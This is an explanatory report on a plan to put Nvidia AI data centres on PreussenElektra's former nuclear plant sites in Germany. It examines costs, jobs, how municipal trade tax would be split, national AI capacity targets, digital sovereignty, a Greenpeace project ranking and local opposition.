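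Telekom's announcement doesn't break down the one billion euros by partner. If a Blackwell chip costs roughly 50,000 euros with its share of the server, 10,000 of them would account for half the total. The 500 MW example would cost about twenty times as much as the partnership.

Telekom said it needed only six months to get from the idea to a working data centre. Schindera reports that Telekom could move that quickly because it was renovating an existing data centre. PreussenElektra has no existing data centre to offer.

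Nvidia sometimes helps pay for data centres. In September 2025, it said that it and partners such as the data centre companies Nscale and CoreWeave would together invest up to 11 billion pounds in British AI data centres (NVIDIA, 2025). Some of that money would return to Nvidia when the partners bought its chips. A similar deal is possible in Germany, but the October announcement doesn't commit Nvidia to one.

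### What the two companies could gain

The racks in the 500 MW example cost about 14 billion euros. Nvidia would share that revenue with the manufacturers that build them, but studying a few sites is still a very cheap way to look for such an order. Nvidia also needs customers to find enough power for the chips it wants to sell. It would earn just as much if customers put the same racks at Dummerstorf, so its interest in PreussenElektra's sites is only weak evidence that those sites are better than others.

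PreussenElektra has to dismantle its plants whether or not anyone wants the land. Selling 20 to 30 hectares as ordinary industrial land would bring in at most 45 million euros, while dismantling a large reactor costs very roughly a billion. With a secured grid connection for 500 MW, the same land might fetch about 250 million, judging by American prices. PreussenElektra therefore has a good reason to apply for grid capacity before finding a tenant, although it would have to pay for planning and risk the deposit.

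### Jobs

Neither company has said how many people a data centre would employ. A large German reactor had roughly 300 to 500 permanent employees, plus staff from outside firms, and about a thousand extra workers came for the yearly inspection. A data centre of several hundred megawatts might need 100 to 300 people, including guards and maintenance crews, which would probably replace fewer than half of the lost jobs.

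Construction would employ more people, perhaps a few thousand at its peak, but only for two or three years. Many would come from elsewhere and leave when it was finished.

The permanent jobs would suit some of the people who already work at the plants. Demary and Küper list electrical engineering, cooling and building technology among the skills that data centres need, and warn of shortages. Workers who maintain high-voltage switchgear and large pumps already know part of that work. But dismantling will employ many of them well into the 2030s, so a data centre that opened in 2031 would at first compete with PreussenElektra for staff rather than hire people who had lost their jobs.

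### Why a town may get little tax

Trade tax (*Gewerbesteuer*) is a local tax on business profits. Municipalities that host sites of the same company normally share its trade tax in proportion to the wages it pays in each, according to *Gewerbesteuerliche Anreize für Gemeinden zur Ansiedlung von Rechenzentren* (2024), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). A town with a data centre gets a small share under this rule, because the building holds billions of euros' worth of equipment but has few employees.

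Suppose an operator makes a taxable profit of 500 million euros and pays 350 million in wages across Germany, 14 million of it at the data centre. The town's share is 4%. The tax office multiplies the profit by a federal rate of 3.5%, and each municipality then applies its own multiplier to its share. With a multiplier of 400%, which is ordinary, the town receives:

500 million × 3.5% × 4% × 400% = 2.8 million euros a year

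Wind and solar farms follow a different rule. For companies that run nothing else, only a tenth of the split depends on wages and nine-tenths on installed capacity. If the same rule applied to the operator, and the data centre had half of its total capacity, the town's share would be:

0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 50% = 45.4%

It would then receive about 32 million euros. The company's total tax bill would stay much the same, so the extra 29 million would come from other municipalities, especially those with large offices.

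Since 2025, the wind and solar rule has also covered companies that only run energy storage. So at present a council near Brokdorf might get more tax from the planned battery than from a data centre that earned far more.

The federal government has started a trade tax reform that would give municipalities with data centres millions and is meant to reduce local resistance, according to heise online's *Steuer-Coup gegen Bürgerproteste* (2026). On 2 December the CDU politician Thomas Jarzombek again promised municipalities a larger share, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Kommunen sollen an Steuern von Rechenzentren verdienen* (2026) reports. The new formula for dividing the tax may differ from the one for wind farms.

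The law already lets the municipalities and the company agree on a different split, so a town doesn't have to wait for the reform. The tax office has to follow the agreement, but the municipalities that would lose money must agree to it too.

The trade tax also isn't split if a separate company owns only this data centre and isn't taxed together with a larger group. The village would then get all of it. At the middle rent in the cost estimate, the 500 MW example would earn roughly 0.7 billion euros a year after costs, and the tax could approach 100 million euros. That would be extraordinary for a village of 1,000 people, though the district and the state would take a large part of it. At the lowest rent, the data centre would make a loss and the village would get no trade tax.

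### Federal and EU targets

The federal government wants to at least double Germany's data centre capacity by 2030 and at least quadruple the part used for AI and other high-performance computing. It set out these aims in its *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026), which it adopted on 18 March and which relies on figures from the research institute Borderstep. These figures cover only the power available to computing equipment.

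| Capacity | 2025, MW | Government aim for 2030, MW | Borderstep's forecast for 2030, MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 2,980 | at least 5,960 | 5,000 |
| AI and high-performance computing | just under 500 | at least about 2,000 | about 2,000 |

Borderstep already expected as much growth in AI capacity as the target requires. The overall target is harder to reach because it is almost 1,000 MW above the forecast. The 2025 starting point for AI capacity is also uncertain. The consultancy Deloitte, which counts every data centre that could run AI, puts it at 1,600 MW, more than three times Borderstep's figure.

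Telekom claims the Munich site would raise German AI computing power by about 50%, but that figure depends heavily on which computers are counted. By Hofer's ratio, the site needs 20 to 25 MW, about 5% of Borderstep's total. New chips do more work per watt than old ones, but hardly ten times more than the average machine in use, so Telekom was probably comparing its site with a much narrower group of computers.

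The 500 MW example would have 417 MW for computing equipment, more than a quarter of the AI capacity the government wants to add. But a project that still needs a grid offer would probably open in 2031 or later and miss the deadline. Data centres elsewhere have already been promised 10.1 GW, and the government can reach its target without PreussenElektra's land.

The strategy gives PreussenElektra a political argument. The government says that planners often give too little thought to reusing existing sites, and it wants data centres spread more evenly across the country. Only 1.4% of data centres are in very rural areas with weak economies.

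The EU has its own programme for "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five, supported by a 20-billion-euro fund, and by that summer it had received 76 expressions of interest. EnBW offered Neckarwestheim for this programme. It is unclear how far the selection had got by early December 2026. Telekom's Munich data centre is a separate project, although Langkamp describes it as preparation for a gigafactory.

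A gigafactory would be close in size to the 500 MW example, since 100,000 Vera Rubin GPUs would need about 434 MW under Supermicro's plan. The GPUs would cost 11 billion euros at the 110,000 euros each assumed earlier, while an equal share of the fund would be 4 billion, so private investors would have to provide most of the money. Neither PreussenElektra nor Nvidia has said that their study is meant for a bid.

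### Would it make Germany more independent?

Telekom promotes its Munich site as "sovereign". Digital sovereignty usually means that a country can use and control important computer systems without depending too much on foreign companies or governments. The federal strategy sets a demanding standard for sovereignty, which includes reducing dependence on dominant non-European suppliers "from the software to the chip".

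A data centre full of Nvidia chips fails the last part of that test. The US government can restrict the export of advanced chips, and in January 2025 it published a rule that would have limited sales to many countries. Germany was exempt, but some EU members, including Poland, were not. The next administration withdrew the rule in May, before it took full effect. If a future US administration stopped deliveries to Germany, the installed chips would keep working, but the operator would struggle to get spare parts and replacements, and after several years its equipment would be out of date.

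A German site could still reduce other kinds of dependence. According to Demary and Küper, many companies use computing power outside Europe, particularly in the United States, and 45% of companies say it matters to them that the data centres they use are in Germany. German authorities can inspect a building in Germany and seize it if necessary.

The operator's nationality matters more than the landowner's. According to the federal strategy, large non-European cloud companies must obey their home countries' laws as well as the EU's, even for data held in Europe. If Telekom or Schwarz ran a data centre at Brokdorf, German companies could store data there without relying on a non-European provider. They would gain much less if an American cloud company rented the whole building, even though PreussenElektra owns the land.

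The government admits that existing and planned AI data centres in Germany use non-European hardware, and that European chips can barely compete. Almost any large AI data centre built in the next few years would also rely on non-European chips, so it would be unfair to hold this against the former nuclear sites in particular. Sovereignty is therefore a decent reason to want a German or European operator, but a poor reason to choose a former nuclear site.

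### The Greenpeace ranking

The environmental group Greenpeace published a ranking of large German data centre projects in November 2026. Kuhn and Vargas (2026), in *Rechenzentren im Greenpeace-Check*, scored 33 projects above 100 MW on twelve indicators, using a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They grouped the indicators into four scores, with half the weight on the environment (E) and a sixth each on social effects (S), governance (G) and political effects (P):

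total = 0.5 × E + (S + G + P) ÷ 6

Only two projects scored better than 2.5, the limit for what Greenpeace calls "still acceptable". Greenpeace found considerable or serious defects in 25 others and called the remaining six untenable.

| Project | Rank | Total | E | S | G | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz, Lübbenau | 1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| maincubes, Nauen | 2 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
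| Schwarz, Dummerstorf | 4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Engrida, Philippsburg | 8 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Advisum, Niederaichbach | 17 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Telis Energie, Mehrum | 27 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| EdgeConneX, Maintal | 33 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Lübbenau's history as a power plant site doesn't seem to be why it came first. Greenpeace praises the top two projects for closed cooling circuits, their own storage and green electricity from the region, all of which a developer could also have on a site that never had a power plant. The project at Mehrum in Lower Saxony, which also has a closed coal plant, came 27th.

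Lübbenau ranks first because of its political score. If it had received a 3.5, the most common political score, its total would be 2.47 and Nauen would rank first with 2.42. The political score seems to depend heavily on the operator, since all nine projects by Amazon, Microsoft and Google received a 5. If one of those companies operated a PreussenElektra project with Lübbenau's other scores, the project's total would be about 2.7 and it would no longer count as acceptable.

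The limit of 2.5 also makes the main result sensitive to the weights. If all four scores counted equally, Nauen would rise to 2.7 and Lübbenau would be the only acceptable project.

Another weakness is that Greenpeace judged plans, most of them incomplete. Governance was the worst category, with an average of about 4.0, largely because developers hadn't disclosed their electricity use, cooling or waste heat. It is fair to criticise developers for this when they are seeking a permit, but a poor governance rating is less useful for judging the harm a finished data centre would do, and it penalises early-stage projects. PreussenElektra and Nvidia would score badly today because they have published none of these figures.

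Greenpeace also warns that a 100 MW data centre can use as much water as a town of up to 20,000 people. This matches Nvidia's figure for cooling towers, but a data centre with dry coolers would use hardly any water. Greenpeace's demand for new renewable power is harder to meet, because the 500 MW example would need about 230 wind turbines that would not otherwise be built.

News coverage up to early December includes no industry reply to the ranking. According to the federal strategy, the industry complains that permits take too long and that rules vary too much from place to place. It can also point to better efficiency, as the average PUE of German data centres has fallen from 1.8 in 2010 to 1.43. But demand grew faster, so total consumption still rose.

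### Reactions near the sites

The clearest local response at one of PreussenElektra's own sites came from Stade. On 30 October the local newspaper asked whether an AI factory was coming to the old plant and said a PreussenElektra statement sounded very much like it (Tageblatt's *Was passiert nach dem Atomzeitalter am Stader AKW-Standort?* (2026)). But the company has not named Stade or any other site.

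News searches up to early December found no public position on the study from the councils, the four state governments concerned or TenneT. There is no project yet for them to approve or reject.

Neighbours may object once there is a specific data centre project. In Maintal, EdgeConneX planned to run its data centre on its own gas-fired power station until a grid connection became available, possibly in 2037. A citizens' group protested, and the company has put the project on hold, according to Kuhn and Vargas. Demary and Küper expect opponents of data centres to organise across regions, as opponents of wind farms have done.

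People near a former nuclear plant may be more used to heavy industry, but they still oppose some projects. At Würgassen, residents campaigned for years against a planned federal logistics centre for radioactive waste before the government dropped it in 2023. A data centre is far less frightening than radioactive waste and would bring some tax revenue, but the dispute at Neckarwestheim suggests that the money may not persuade everyone.

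The council's opinion matters because a large data centre usually needs a local development plan, and developers have no legal right to one. If a council near one of PreussenElektra's sites refused to adopt a plan, a data centre there would probably not be built, even if the site suited Nvidia and TenneT had spare power. At Neckarwestheim, the joint planning authority also has to change the land-use plan for three municipalities, according to Verwaltungsgemeinschaft Lauffen.
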